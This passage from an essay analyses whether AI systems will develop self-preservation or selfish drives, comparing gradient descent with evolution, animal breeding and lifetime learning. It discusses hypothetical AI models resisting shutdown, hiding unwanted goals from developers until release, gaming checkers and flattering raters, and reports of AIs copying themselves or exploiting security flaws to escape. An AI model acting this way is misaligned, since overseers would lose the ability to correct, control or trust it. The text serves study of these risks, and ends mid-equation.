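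In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, the systems theorist Francis Heylighen rejects instrumental convergence altogether. He appeals to the frame problem, the difficulty of deciding what is relevant when almost anything might be. A chess player with about 30 possible moves in each of 60 turns faces 30<sup>60</sup>, or about 4 × 10<sup>88</sup>, possible games, and the real world is far less orderly. An AI that tried to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to consider termites, rust, sunspots, nesting birds and more other possibilities than any computer could get through, however powerful it was. Removing one obstacle could also worsen another, since replacing wood with metal to stop the termites would make the rust worse.

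Heylighen concludes that a working intelligence can't derive everything it does from one overriding goal. Animals manage without one because many separate values direct their attention and limit each other. Language models do so by producing continuations that would be plausible in human writing, and a proposal to make paperclips out of people would not be.

This is a good reason to doubt that an AI could foresee and prevent everything that might stop it. But an AI doesn't need a complete list of obstacles to notice an email saying that it will be shut down at five o'clock, just as Deep Blue didn't need to examine 10<sup>88</sup> games to beat the world champion. Learned habits of attention could make that email stand out, much as the smell of a fox stands out to a rat. The fact that language models choose plausible steps doesn't help much either, since characters in human writing very often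 try to stay alive. Having many values might moderate an AI's behaviour, as Heylighen says, but if most of those values concern the future, the AI still has a reason to survive. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect a messy collection of motives, so their argument doesn't depend on the single-minded maximiser that he criticises.

### What one case can support

Doomimir calls human evolution the only example of an outer optimisation process producing a general intelligence, and *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* describes an argument that relies on this "one case". Humans are a counterexample to the claim that a process which rewards X must produce a mind that wants X, and one counterexample is enough to refute it. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts this much, and the paper on learned optimisation presents evolution only as an evocative analogy and, to some extent, a proof that mismatch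 can occur.

One case is much weaker evidence of how often mismatch occurs. Suppose a person starts out considering every rate from 0 to 100 percent equally likely, so she puts the chance of mismatch in the next case at one half. After seeing one mismatch, she should raise it to two thirds, by Laplace's rule of succession. Even this increase assumes that AI training is the same kind of case as evolution, and each relevant difference between them moves her estimate back towards one half.

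Other species provide limited evidence. Squirrels don't want fitness either, but they couldn't have understood it, so they can't show what happens when a creature understands what shaped it and already has other motives. *The Standard Analogy* mentions insects bred for small populations, which ate larvae instead of having fewer young. Like the vicious hens that laid the most eggs, these insects show that selection can achieve a result in a way the breeder didn't intend. This is useful evidence for mismatch, but not evidence about general intelligence.

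Human evolution is stronger evidence about AI when the explanation for what happened in humans also applies to AI. The explanation for mismatched goals does apply, since training, like natural selection, responds to what a system does and not to why it does it. The explanation for the human desire to survive is more particular, because it depends on bodies that die and carry the genes for avoiding death. Someone can therefore consistently cite humans as evidence that AIs will have unintended goals, but not as evidence that AIs will want to live.

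## The view that AI systems are bred for usefulness and lack a source of self-interest

In the 2019 Scientific American article *Don't Fear the Terminator*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue that AI systems might have no wish to live because they did not go through natural selection. Animals use their intelligence to survive because selection gave them survival instincts. AI systems had no need to evolve such instincts, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. Zador and LeCun add that even in animals, intelligence does not always come with a drive for dominance. Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate.

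The argument assumes that people can give AI systems the goals they intend, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny. It also assumes that natural selection will play no part in how AI develops, which Hendrycks denies. In *The Selfish Machine?*, a 2025 reply to Hendrycks, Boudry and Friederich accept that selection acts on AI systems but deny that this kind of selection favours selfish ones.

### How Darwinian AI development is

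Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection are only a minimum, and populations that meet them can evolve in very different ways. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith describes these differences with "Darwinian spaces", in which each population is a point and each axis measures one respect in which its evolution resembles the textbook case. One axis might show how accurately offspring copy their parents, and another how much success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. Most wild animals are near the corner that represents the textbook case. Computer viruses are further away, since most of them spread without mutating. Empires are also further away, because they can outgrow their rivals but don't have offspring.

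Boudry and Friederich place AI development a long way from the wild animals.

| | Animals in the wild | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Where new variants come from | Random mutation and the mixing of parents' genes | Largely designers' decisions, with some trial and error |
| Size of the changes | Mostly small | Sometimes a complete redesign |
| Whom a variant inherits from | One or two parents | Many earlier systems, including competitors' |
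| What decides which variants multiply | Success in surviving and mating | People's choices |

The last row matters most to their argument. Even if new variants arose at random, a person choosing between them could favour traits that would be useless or fatal in the wild. They therefore think Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. He relies on the minimal sense, which covers poodles as well as wolves, to show that AI systems undergo selection. But his evidence that selection produces selfishness comes from animals that compete without anyone choosing between them.

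Boudry and Friederich also use "selfish" more narrowly than Hendrycks does. They call an AI selfish if it unconditionally aims to keep existing, whatever its designers want. This is close to a self-preservation drive, and they could be right that selection by people doesn't produce one, even if ruthless systems spread as Hendrycks predicts.

### Breeders and their measures

Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, because most of them choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich argue that AI systems are domesticated because people decide which ones to develop and release. Dog breeders have often killed or refused to breed dogs that attacked people, which helped meeker dogs pass on their genes. Companies that discard deceptive or disobedient AI systems similarly select against selfishness.

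Boudry and Friederich stress that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe". People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. In those cases the breeders get what they want. The vicious hens are a harder case for the argument, because people controlled their breeding and nobody wanted viciousness. It resulted from selecting hens by the number of eggs each one laid.

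Competition might push AI companies towards a bad measure. Boudry and Friederich respond by pointing to aviation, where companies compete hard but safety has greatly improved. Passengers prefer safe airlines, and regulators insist on safety. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. In *The Selfish Machine*, a shorter essay on the same argument, Boudry (2025) extends the point to rival states, arguing that even a government that wants killer robots won't want them to turn on it.

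Aviation shows that competition can improve safety when failures, such as plane crashes, are easy to see and costly to the company responsible. The profitable crimes of Hendrycks's law-breaking agent might be hard to see and cost its owner little. But that agent would be ruthless on its owner's behalf, and it could succeed without any wish to survive.

### The tame foxes

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness in Novosibirsk, to find out how wolves might have become dogs. His colleague Lyudmila Trut, who continued the work after his death, described its first forty years in *American Scientist* in 1999. The experiment started with 30 males and 100 vixens, most of them from a fur farm in Estonia. Every month an experimenter offered each pup food while trying to stroke it. The team gave each fox a final tameness score at sexual maturity, around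 seven or eight months, and usually let no more than 5 percent of the males and about 20 percent of the females breed. Nobody trained the foxes, and most had only brief contact with people, so that any lasting rise in tameness would be inherited.

By the sixth generation, some pups whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters as dogs do. These foxes, which Trut's team called the elite, made up 18 percent of pups in the tenth generation, 35 percent in the twentieth, and 70 to 80 percent after 30 to 35 generations.

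In 2020 the biologist Kathryn Lord and her colleagues objected that the founding foxes were not wild. They descended from animals on fur farms in eastern Canada, where people had bred foxes since the nineteenth century. Accounts of the experiment had credited features such as spotted coats to selection for tameness, but some of these features already existed on the farms. This criticism is mainly about whether breeding for tameness also changes an animal's appearance, so it does not cast doubt on the rise in tameness. But it makes the experiment a poor guide to how quickly people could tame a wild species, since decades of farming may already have made the foxes tamer.

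The foxes support Boudry and Friederich's claim that strong selection by people can produce friendliness, but the change may be limited, because selection delayed the foxes' fear without removing it. Ordinary fox pups begin to show fear at about six weeks, and the tame ones at nine weeks or later, which gives them longer to get used to people.

### What breeding leaves in place

Farm animals have kept their survival drives through thousands of years of breeding. Boudry points out that cattle, sheep and pigs are more docile than their wild ancestors but still struggle when somebody tries to slaughter them. He contrasts them with a cow in Douglas Adams's novel *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe*, which wants to be eaten and recommends parts of its own body to the diners. Boudry thinks AI systems should be at least as willing to be switched off as this cow is to be eaten.

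Avoiding self-interest may be easier for AI developers than for animal breeders. Cattle were trying to stay alive long before anyone farmed them, so a breeder who wanted Adams's cow would have to remove drives that nearly all the animal's ancestors needed. A neural network starts as random numbers, so developers would have to remove a survival drive only if the network acquired one during training.

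For language models, however, the random numbers are only the start of pretraining. By the time developers begin to reward particular behaviour, the network has learned to continue human writing, including pleas for mercy and stories about robots that refuse to be switched off. It can therefore imitate a creature that wants to live. This doesn't prove that the model itself wants to live, since an actor can do the same without fearing death. But later training could strengthen behaviour that is already there, which would be easier than producing it from nothing.

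### Bodies that maintain themselves

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen gives a deeper reason to think that AI lacks drives of its own. A living thing must constantly rebuild its own parts or die, so it has to keep finding food and water and avoiding damage. A river also depends on a supply of water but does nothing to end a drought, whereas a thirsty animal will travel a long way to drink and a plant will grow deeper roots. Even a bacterium changes direction when the food around it becomes scarcer. Heylighen traces all values to the difference between what keeps an organism alive and what threatens it.

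A data centre's staff and equipment supply the electricity that a language model needs, and this need plays no role in the model's decisions. If the power failed, the model would simply stop. Heylighen concludes that such models have only "acquired preferences", which they pick up from human text and feedback, and have nothing of their own to protect.

Needing something doesn't by itself create a drive to get it. People need oxygen, but their urge to breathe responds mainly to carbon dioxide, so a person who breathes pure nitrogen can pass out without feeling short of breath. Our ancestors rarely encountered air that was low in oxygen but not high in carbon dioxide, so a response to carbon dioxide was usually enough to protect them. Conversely, a robot vacuum cleaner returns to its charger when its battery is low because its designers programmed it to, even though it doesn't rebuild itself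 and didn't evolve by natural selection.

Training, like evolution, could favour self-preservation. Suppose a developer trains an agent to run an online shop for a month and to pay for its own computing out of the profits. An agent that ran out of money would stop working and score badly, so training would favour whatever kept it running. The agent might learn only to check its balance, or it might develop a concern with continuing to run that lasted beyond the task. Today's chatbots may lack such a concern partly because their success in training seldom depends on staying in operation. Developers could make it depend on that without giving them bodies.

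### Whether a deployed model has a stake

In the July 2026 essay *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry argues that a deployed language model can't deceive people for its own benefit. A moth with misleading patterns on its wings doesn't know that it is deceiving anyone, but its genes benefit if the patterns fool birds, because more copies of them will exist. Fooling a user doesn't affect how many copies of a chatbot there will be. Boudry therefore considers a chatbot's deception only apparent, like its declarations of love.

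The premise is not always true, as the endearing chatbot example showed. But a chatbot's influence on its own future is usually much weaker and less direct than selection on a moth's wings.

A bigger problem is that a creature can want something without having a stake of this kind. A man who has had a vasectomy and has no living relatives will still run from a bear, even though escaping won't add any copies of his genes to the next generation. He runs because selection on his ancestors left him with fear. Likewise, any motives in a deployed model would come from earlier training and could persist even if nothing that happened afterwards affected its future copies.

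Boudry's argument depends on distinguishing two meanings of "goal". In his view, evolved creatures have lasting drives that don't change with the context and that belong to a coherent self, whereas digital systems have narrow targets that apply only in a given context and involve no self. He adds that developers increasingly build AI products out of many models that start up for a single task and then stop, which leaves no lasting entity for a drive to belong to. A commenter on his essay replies that AI agents are pursuing goals over longer and longer periods, and expects agents with a stable identity soon.

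Boudry's two categories leave out some important cases. An impersonal goal, such as wanting malaria gone, can be lasting and broad without involving a self. If LeDoux is right that defence, feeding and other functions have separate circuits, animals' drives don't all belong to a coherent self either. A model could in principle have several narrow habits, such as finishing what it has started and restoring processes that fail, that together made it hard to shut down.

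### Training as a kind of breeding

Boudry and Friederich mostly discuss how people choose between finished systems, but breeding may also be a better comparison for gradient descent itself than natural selection is. A breeder decides where the animals live and which ones reproduce. Developers similarly choose the text and tasks that a model learns from and what earns a reward.

If AI training resembles dog breeding, the relevant question is how closely dogs match what their breeders wanted. The usual objection, that humans don't want inclusive fitness, doesn't test this. People bred dogs to behave well in human company, and dogs fit that aim fairly well. They have smaller adrenal glands than wolves and lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol, and the breeds that attack people unprovoked are mostly ones that breeders selected for aggression.

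Gradient descent also has advantages over breeding. A breeder has to wait for a useful variation to appear, whereas gradient descent adjusts every weight in a direction that improves the score. A trained network can also represent an idea as complicated as "what the developers would want", which nobody could breed into a dog's genome. But a model can understand this idea without caring about it.

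The comparison is less reassuring if one imagines a dog far more intelligent than any person. It might love and protect its owners, but prefer owners who never left for work and always wanted to play, and replace humanity with them. The dog wouldn't need to be selfish to do this, because its affection would be for features that people shared with something it could make. Breeders who raised a dog's intelligence gradually would have time to notice and correct such a preference if it showed in the dog's behaviour before the dog could act on it.

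### Selecting on what shows

Breeders can usually judge an animal only by how it looks and behaves. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that people will have to judge complex AI systems the same way, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Suppose a model does something disastrous once in a million conversations. A developer that tests it in 10,000 conversations has about a 1 percent chance of seeing the failure. If the public then has ten million conversations with the model each day, the failure will happen about ten times a day.

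Boudry grants that developers may be unable to see why their systems behave as they do, but replies that breeders worked this way for thousands of years, knowing nothing about genes. He and Friederich admit that breeding sometimes went wrong, as when a new variety of potato turned out to be poisonous. But they deny that ignorance of the mechanism makes selection blind, since a farmer can choose a gentle dog without being able to explain why it is gentle.

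Unlike a dog, however, an AI system might know what its breeders are looking for, and it could behave gently until it had been released. Boudry and Friederich reply that this explanation risks being circular, because it assumes an AI already selfish enough to hide its selfishness and doesn't explain where the selfishness came from. That is a good reply to somebody who uses deception to explain a survival drive. But any lasting goal that developers would want to remove could give a model a reason to hide it. Carlsmith's model that wants to make as much X as possible has such a reason, even though it isn't selfish in Boudry and Friederich's sense. They leave these cases aside because natural selection didn't cause them.

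AI development also differs from animal breeding in selecting for cognitive ability. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research press release about an earlier paper by Müller and his colleagues, explains that breeders mostly selected for traits that didn't affect their control over the animals. A cow that gives more milk is no better at opening gates. However, an AI that is better at solving problems may also be better at deceiving people and escaping. This ability doesn't give the AI a motive to escape, but it means that an unintended motive would do more damage in an AI than a dog's remaining wolfishness does.

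### When Boudry and Friederich would expect selfish AI

Like Hendrycks, Boudry and Friederich would expect AI systems that "went feral", as escaped farm animals do, to end up seeking dominance and resisting being switched off. For this to happen, the systems would have to copy themselves without human supervision over many generations. The copies would have to vary, and competition for resources such as money and computing power would have to decide which of them multiplied. Boudry and Friederich borrow an example from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who imagines an army breeding the perfect soldier. Millions of robots fight inside a walled jungle for control of a factory, and the winners use it to make more robots like themselves.

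They can't rule out that somebody will set up such a contest deliberately or that AI systems will escape by accident, but they doubt that escape alone would be enough. Intelligent AIs might plan their own development, and selection would no longer be blind. This argument is persuasive if a single AI, or a group that can enforce agreements, is in charge, but it is weaker if many AIs compete. Even if each designed its successors carefully, the designs that captured the most computing power would still become the most common. Harris's model combines deliberate design with selection between lineages in this way.

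The critics disagree most about how close AI is to uncontrolled evolution. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry notes that Müller and his colleagues distinguish "breeder scenarios" from "ecosystem scenarios" much as he and Friederich distinguish domestication from blind evolution. Müller and his colleagues think that a breeder scenario could turn into an ecosystem scenario. They cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or exploited security flaws to make unauthorised copies. They accept that evolution didn't produce these abilities, but say that they make uncontrolled evolution possible.

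They also argue that control has to be complete, because imperfect control selects for whatever evades it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose people hold the number of supervised AIs at 1,000, while one AI escapes and its descendants increase by 10 percent per generation. The escaped AIs will outnumber the supervised ones after 73 generations, which might not take long for software. Boudry considers today's systems far from this point, but he supports a ban on releasing AI agents that can replicate themselves. He thinks that if some escaped anyway, people would need domesticated AIs to hunt them down.

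## The view that learning within a lifetime is the closer comparison

Boudry and Friederich compare AI developers to breeders, who choose which animals reproduce. But someone who wants a good sheepdog also trains the puppy. Breeding gives the puppy a brain that treats food and praise as rewards, and the puppy then learns from experience what to do and what to want. Some AI researchers think gradient descent is much more like training the puppy than like the evolution of dogs. On this view, the best evidence about an AI's goals comes from how animals and people acquire theirs during their lives.

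### What genes can write into a brain

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain's algorithms, divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* compares the learning subsystem to a neural network that starts with random weights and changes with experience. The steering subsystem is mostly inborn, and it supplies the rewards that determine what the learning subsystem learns. For example, a child is born with a brain that treats sugar as a reward, but she starts to want lollipops only after tasting one.

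One reason for this arrangement is that genomes are small, as Zador pointed out in *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019). The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each worth two bits of information, so it holds about 6 billion bits. A brain has about 86 billion neurons with roughly 1,000 connections each, and identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes about 36 bits. A full list of the brain's connections would need about 3 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits, about 500,000 times what the genome can hold. Genes can give only general rules for wiring a brain and detailed instructions for a few circuits.

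It is harder still for genes to specify what a brain values. A mutation that made people want grandchildren would have to attach that desire to the brain's concept of a grandchild, but the brain forms that concept through learning, and genes have no direct way to locate it. Desire for sugar and aversion to pain are much easier to specify, because the senses detect sugar and pain directly. In *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (2022), the AI researcher Quintin Pope notes that none of our distant ancestors even had the concept of inclusive fitness. None of them could value it more than others did, so selection had no differences to act on.

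Zador himself drew a different lesson from the size of the genome. He thinks most animal behaviour is inborn, since foals can walk within hours of birth and spiders hunt without being taught, and that the genome's short instructions must therefore be very good. So he compares much of an artificial network's training to evolution. His argument is more persuasive for spiders than for human values, many of which concern things no gene describes, such as football clubs.

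### Gradient descent as a kind of experience

The "AGI" in Pope's title stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can. He argues that gradient descent changes the network that does the thinking, as experience changes a brain, whereas evolution changes only the genes, which then build a brain that learns. A genome also has far fewer adjustable parts than a brain or a large neural network, and experience with AI suggests that the number of adjustable parts strongly affects how a system learns.

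He adds that human learning is easier to study. Humans evolved once, under pressures that nobody can now measure well, whereas billions of people are forming values today. In 2022 he put about 60 percent of the weight on human learning and 4 percent on evolution when predicting how an AI's values would relate to its training. The rest went to other evidence, including experiments on AI systems, which he later weighed more heavily. But nearly all people have similar reward circuits, so we can learn from them how upbringing affects values, but much less about what different rewards would do.

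Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, uses the same idea to reinterpret examples such as contraception. In the usual account, selection trained humans in one environment, and they then misbehaved in another. Pope replies that modern people, including couples who use contraception, have done all their learning in the modern environment. He therefore compares ancestral and modern humans to two models that a developer trains separately with the same program on different data, and finds it unsurprising that they behave differently.

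Comparing AI training to learning within a lifetime moves the mismatch but doesn't remove it. A person's values can depart from fitness in two places. The brain's rewards may differ from what spreads genes, and the person may come to value something other than those rewards. Likewise, an AI's training score may differ from what developers want, and the model may learn a goal other than a high score. Evolution is still an example of the first problem, a poor match between an aim and a reward. Pope replies that developers have far more control than evolution did. They choose the data and the rewards, and they can step in when a model learns the wrong thing, whereas evolution never corrects anybody during a lifetime.

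To explain how rewards lead to values, Pope relies on the AI researcher Alex Turner's *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022). Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever thoughts led to it. If a child thinks of a red jar, opens it and finds sweets, the child will think of the jar more often. The child comes to want the sweets, and this doesn't require a desire for the brain's own reward signal. Someone who never thinks about inclusive fitness can't come to value it this way, but values form easily around people and lollipops because everybody learns early what they are.

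Pope illustrates the result with a button that would give a person the greatest possible reward but also kill someone she loves. Most people wouldn't press it. They fail to maximise reward, but in a fairly predictable way, because they stick to what they already care about. Similarly, Pope doubts that a person who loves dogs would get rid of them if she became vastly more powerful. Drug addiction is a less comforting case, because people who refuse a drug for the sake of their families may, after taking it for a while, neglect their families to get more.

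### What kinds of goals this predicts

An animal's bodily rewards concern its own body, so the values it learns from them are often self-regarding. Developers can attach reward to anything. If Turner is right, a model will tend to want the kinds of things it was thinking about when it earned reward. A model rewarded for mathematical proofs might come to value correct proofs, or, if it spent its time thinking about the program that checks them, it might instead value getting past the checker. It would come to value its own survival, or loyalty to other AIs, only if thinking about that regularly helped it earn reward.

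If this comparison is right, whether an AI becomes selfish depends on the details of its training, so the comparison gives no general reason to expect either selfishness or kindness. Humans are often kind, but if their kindness comes from particular rewards that AI systems lack, observing human learning could make people too optimistic about AI.

### Whether kindness needs its own rewards

In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien* (December 2025), Byrnes proposes that the human brain has a reward he calls Approval Reward. It makes a person feel good when a friend is pleased with her and bad when the friend is annoyed. The reward also responds to imagined approval, so she may take pride in an honest act that nobody will ever learn about. He hypothesizes that the reward comes from a few groups of cells in the hypothalamus.

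He argues that ordinary rewards for good behaviour wouldn't have the same effect. If somebody secretly rewarded a robot whenever she noticed it following the rules, the robot would learn to want her to notice, and would have no objection to breaking the rules when she wasn't watching. Approval Reward works differently because it responds to a person's own thoughts as well as to what others see them do.

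In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (July 2026), Byrnes describes another social reward, Sympathy Reward, which makes a friend's happiness pleasant and a friend's suffering unpleasant. He thinks it leads to wanting people to feel good, which is a roughly impersonal goal. Approval Reward produces more self-regarding desires, such as wanting to be an honest or admirable person. Each reward also has a reversed version for enemies, so people enjoy an enemy's suffering and like to provoke him. Together the four rewards could produce something like the parochial altruism in Choi and Bowles's model. But developers could leave the two hostile rewards out of an AI, and Byrnes thinks they should.

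*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026) describes the artificial superintelligence (ASI) that Byrnes expects without such rewards. It would learn as a brain does, by reinforcement and planning, and algorithms of this type look for whatever actions best achieve an objective. An AI with the goal of making people happy might therefore drug them by force, and one that learns that lying is bad might avoid only the lies that people could detect. Byrnes says that evolution "did go out of its way" to prevent this in humans by giving them social instincts. His word "sociopath" is slightly misleading, since the AI that drugs people has an impersonal goal. It would lie and steal to increase human happiness, and might accept being replaced by a machine that produced more of it.

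A rival explanation of kindness, that people learn it because it usually benefits them and then keep the habit, does not easily explain guilt. Using a bookmark is usually useful too, but nobody feels guilty about not using one. Byrnes also points out, in a comment on *Four LLM loss functions four flavors of LLM misalignment* (August 2026), that some sociopaths grow up in loving families. This suggests that a good upbringing isn't enough without the right inborn rewards, but it is much weaker evidence for the particular rewards he proposes.

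Even copying those rewards into an AI might not work, and Byrnes argues both sides of this at length. When he feels tempted to say something dishonest, he imagines somebody catching him. A superintelligence might think of lies that nobody could catch, and then nothing would hold it back. On the other hand, people sometimes care how they would look to a cartoon character, and nobody, however powerful, can deceive or brainwash a character who doesn't exist.

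### Language models as imitators

Today's language models mostly don't behave like sociopaths, and Byrnes attributes this to how they learn. In pretraining they learn to predict human writing, and they then produce what they would have predicted. A model can pick up kindness this way without being rewarded for it, because the people it imitates are often kind, but it can pick up jealousy and spite just as easily. According to his August essay, later stages of training add other faults. Training for human approval encourages flattery, training for another AI model's approval encourages tricking that model, and training against automatic checks encourages doing anything that passes them. He leaves open whether any motives lie behind this behaviour.

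Of these sources, imitation is the most likely to pass on a human-like wish to survive, or loyalty to one's own kind. But Byrnes expects imitation's influence to fade. He imagines millions of AI models shut in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years, which must develop new sciences without human help. He thinks only success at some objective could reliably determine which new ideas the models keep, and that the human text would account for less and less of what they had learned.

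One commenter on the February essay suggests that a model that starts by imitating people could become a capable planner and still have human-like goals. Another thinks developers could keep training a model's character alongside everything else, and that a model, like a person, would interpret new experiences in light of the values it already had. If character training made up a fixed share of all training, its influence wouldn't necessarily fade, though the model might learn to behave well only in situations that resembled that training. A commenter on the December essay says it seems very feasible to build sophisticated AI that doesn't ruthlessly maximise anything, and that developers appear to be doing so now.

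### How well genes have managed brains

Biology can also support a more hopeful argument. Genes can't see, learn or plan, yet animals that can do all three spend most of their lives doing things that spread their genes. This happens through many separate rewards, such as those for food, mates and offspring. If something as limited as a genome can guide such a capable learner, people might be able to guide AI too.

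This record looks better than it should because only the successes survived. Animals whose brains rewarded them for swimming towards predators left no descendants, and developers can't risk nearly as many failures with a powerful AI. But the failures don't prove that the problem is hard, because evolution solves every problem by trial and error on an enormous scale, including ones that an engineer would find easy.

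*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* adds that if intelligent species often lost interest in reproducing, we might expect to find the ruins of elephant or dinosaur cities, but there are none. This is more likely because hardly any species became intelligent enough to build cities. If so, the lack of ruins is little evidence of what usually happens to species that do.

The success of genes is also only partly a good model for AI, because brains that help their genes spread are largely concerned with their own food, safety and young. Developers who copied the method of using many narrow rewards would need to choose different rewards.

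### Simulations with both levels

In AI research, an engineer usually writes the reward function, the rule that determines how much reward each outcome earns. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) contrasts this with animals, whose rewards come from evolution. Some researchers have used simulated evolution to generate reward functions, to find out which drives it produces.

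*Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (1991), by David Ackley and Michael Littman, describes simulated creatures that live among food, obstacles and carnivores. Each creature has two small neural networks. One chooses actions and changes as the creature learns. The other, which genes fix for life, judges whether things are going well, and its judgments are the creature's only reward. A creature with bad judgment learns to harm itself, for example by running towards carnivores. Selection acts on individuals, and over many generations it favours those whose judging network treats food as good and danger as bad.

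Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto, in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009), searched through many reward functions. In one experiment, an agent lives on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another, and can eat only when it isn't thirsty. The researchers measured an agent's fitness only by how much of the time it wasn't hungry, yet agents did best with rewards that made thirst unpleasant as well. An evolved drive can therefore make an agent dislike something for its own sake, even if that thing affects fitness only indirectly. The survey *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that near-exhaustive searches for good reward functions are slow.

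A more recent simulation by Kanagawa and Doya (2025), *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, has up to 450 prey and 50 predators. Every newborn starts with a random neural network and has to learn how to behave. From its parent it inherits only four numbers, with small mutations, which set its reward at each moment:

reward = *w*<sub>eat</sub> × food + 0.01 *w*<sub>act</sub> × effort + 0.1 *w*<sub>prey</sub> × closeness of prey + 0.1 *w*<sub>pred</sub> × closeness of predators.

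Animals with more energy are more likely to reproduce and less likely to die, so selection again acts on individuals. After nearly 500 generations of prey, eating had become rewarding in every run. Prey often evolved to dislike seeing predators, but in two of the five runs most of them liked it. These prey also strongly liked seeing each other, and may have relied on crowding together for safety. In another run, two families lived side by side. One kept to larger groups, while the other was more solitary, turned away from predators more sharply and eventually became more numerous.

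No term in this formula rewards survival, but the evolved rewards helped the prey to survive. They were also quite specific. In a version with pits instead of predators, an animal that fell into a pit lost at least half the energy that prey typically need to carry, yet no fear of pits evolved. The prey's liking for company need not be altruistic, since a crowd may protect every animal in it.

Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) tried to produce altruistic agents in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*. In one of their games, five agents collect apples worth one point each. The apples grow only if some agent leaves the orchard to clean polluted water, which earns no points. Each agent learns from its own points plus an extra reward, which a small evolved network calculates from how well every agent has been doing or expects to do. For example, an agent could evolve to dislike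 being much better off than the others.

Evolutionary theory predicts that such rewards won't produce altruism if agents meet at random and selection favours those with the most points. The researchers tried two remedies. One was assortment, which put cooperative agents in games with each other. The other gave all five players in a game the same reward network and selected these networks by the group's total points, while still selecting the players' other networks by individual points. With shared reward networks, agents learned to cooperate even though they met at random. This resembles Muir's method of breeding from whole cages of hens, but here group selection changed what the agents found rewarding rather than only removing a harmful habit. Unlike animals, new agents also inherited what earlier ones had learned.

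These results support Byrnes's claim that social rewards can evolve and lead a learner to cooperate, and they show that developers can create such rewards without real evolution. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) proposes rewarding agents directly for inclusive fitness. If an agent's genes match another's in eight places out of ten, it receives 0.8 points at each step for as long as that set of genes survives. No genome could have given an animal this reward, because an animal can't read its neighbours' genes.

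### Whether a conversation is the real lifetime

Language models also learn without any change to their weights. A user can explain an invented card game to a model and then play it with the model. What the model learned is lost when the conversation ends, much as what an animal learned is lost when it dies. Some people therefore compare a conversation to a lifetime, the weights to a genome, and gradient descent to evolution. That would restore the comparison Pope rejects, and a model might form new goals while it worked, as a child does while growing up.

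Pope argues that the dangerous features of human evolution came from an extreme imbalance between learning within a lifetime and selection across generations. If a brain changes twice a second for 20 years, it goes through about 1.2 billion unsupervised updates for each generation of selection. Training a model to reason at length before it answers is a step toward that imbalance. But if each word counts as one step of learning, a model that writes 100,000 words before each training update still has a ratio about 12,000 times smaller.

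Even if a conversation is like a lifetime, a model starts it more like an adult than a newborn. A model with 100 billion 16-bit weights stores over 250 times as much information as human DNA. Its weights already represent concepts such as grandchildren, honesty and shutdown when the conversation begins, and gradient descent can attach motives to these concepts directly. Evolution couldn't do this, so it had to use crude rewards.

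The comparison with evolution would become stronger if models did more of their learning after training. Pope observes that human abilities grew rapidly once culture allowed each generation to pass on what it had learned. An AI agent that runs a business for years could do something similar by leaving notes for its later runs. If one run found that it lost customers whenever somebody switched it off, it might advise the next to avoid interruptions. After many such notes, the agent could be trying hard to keep itself running, even though training had never rewarded it for doing so.

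## Where the mathematics of selection and gradient descent agree and differ

Gradient descent resembles natural selection in working by small improvements, even if it is more like learning within a lifetime than like evolution. Under some conditions, their steps point in the same direction. One of those conditions rules out competition between individuals, and such competition is a large part of why natural selection favored selfishness in animals.

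### Selection as a gradient step

Lande (1976), in *Natural Selection and Random Genetic Drift in Phenotypic Evolution*, worked out how quickly selection changes the average of a trait, such as the size of a tooth. Individuals with more offspring count for more in the next generation. If offspring fully inherit the trait, its average, *m*, therefore moves by the covariance between trait and fitness, divided by the average fitness, *W*. (This is the covariance term in Price's equation.) When the trait follows a bell curve, the covariance equals the variance times the slope of *W*, which gives

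Δ*m* = *V* ∂(log *W*)/∂*m*.

*V* is the heritable variance, or how much individuals differ in ways their offspring inherit. The slope is the rate at which log *W* would rise if the average trait increased. Gradient descent similarly changes each weight by a step size times a slope, but it moves down a slope of error instead of up a slope of fitness.

Suppose the trait averages 0, and an individual with trait *z* has log fitness −(*z* − 1)²/2, so the best value is 1. The slope at 0 is about 1. If the variance *V* is 0.01, selection moves the average by about 0.01 in one generation, and gradient descent with a step size of 0.01 would move a weight the same distance in one step. If mutation keeps *V* constant, the population will be 63 percent of the way to the best value after 100 generations, and so will the weight after 100 steps. If offspring only copy their parents, selection gradually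 reduces the variation, and the population gets only halfway in that time.

Heritable variance thus corresponds to the step size in gradient descent. A trait with no heritable variance can't evolve, however useful it would be, as Pope argued about a desire for inclusive fitness. In gradient descent, the developer sets the step size, and every weight can change.

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, extends the resemblance to most learning algorithms. He writes each change as

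Δθ = *Mf* + *b* + ξ,

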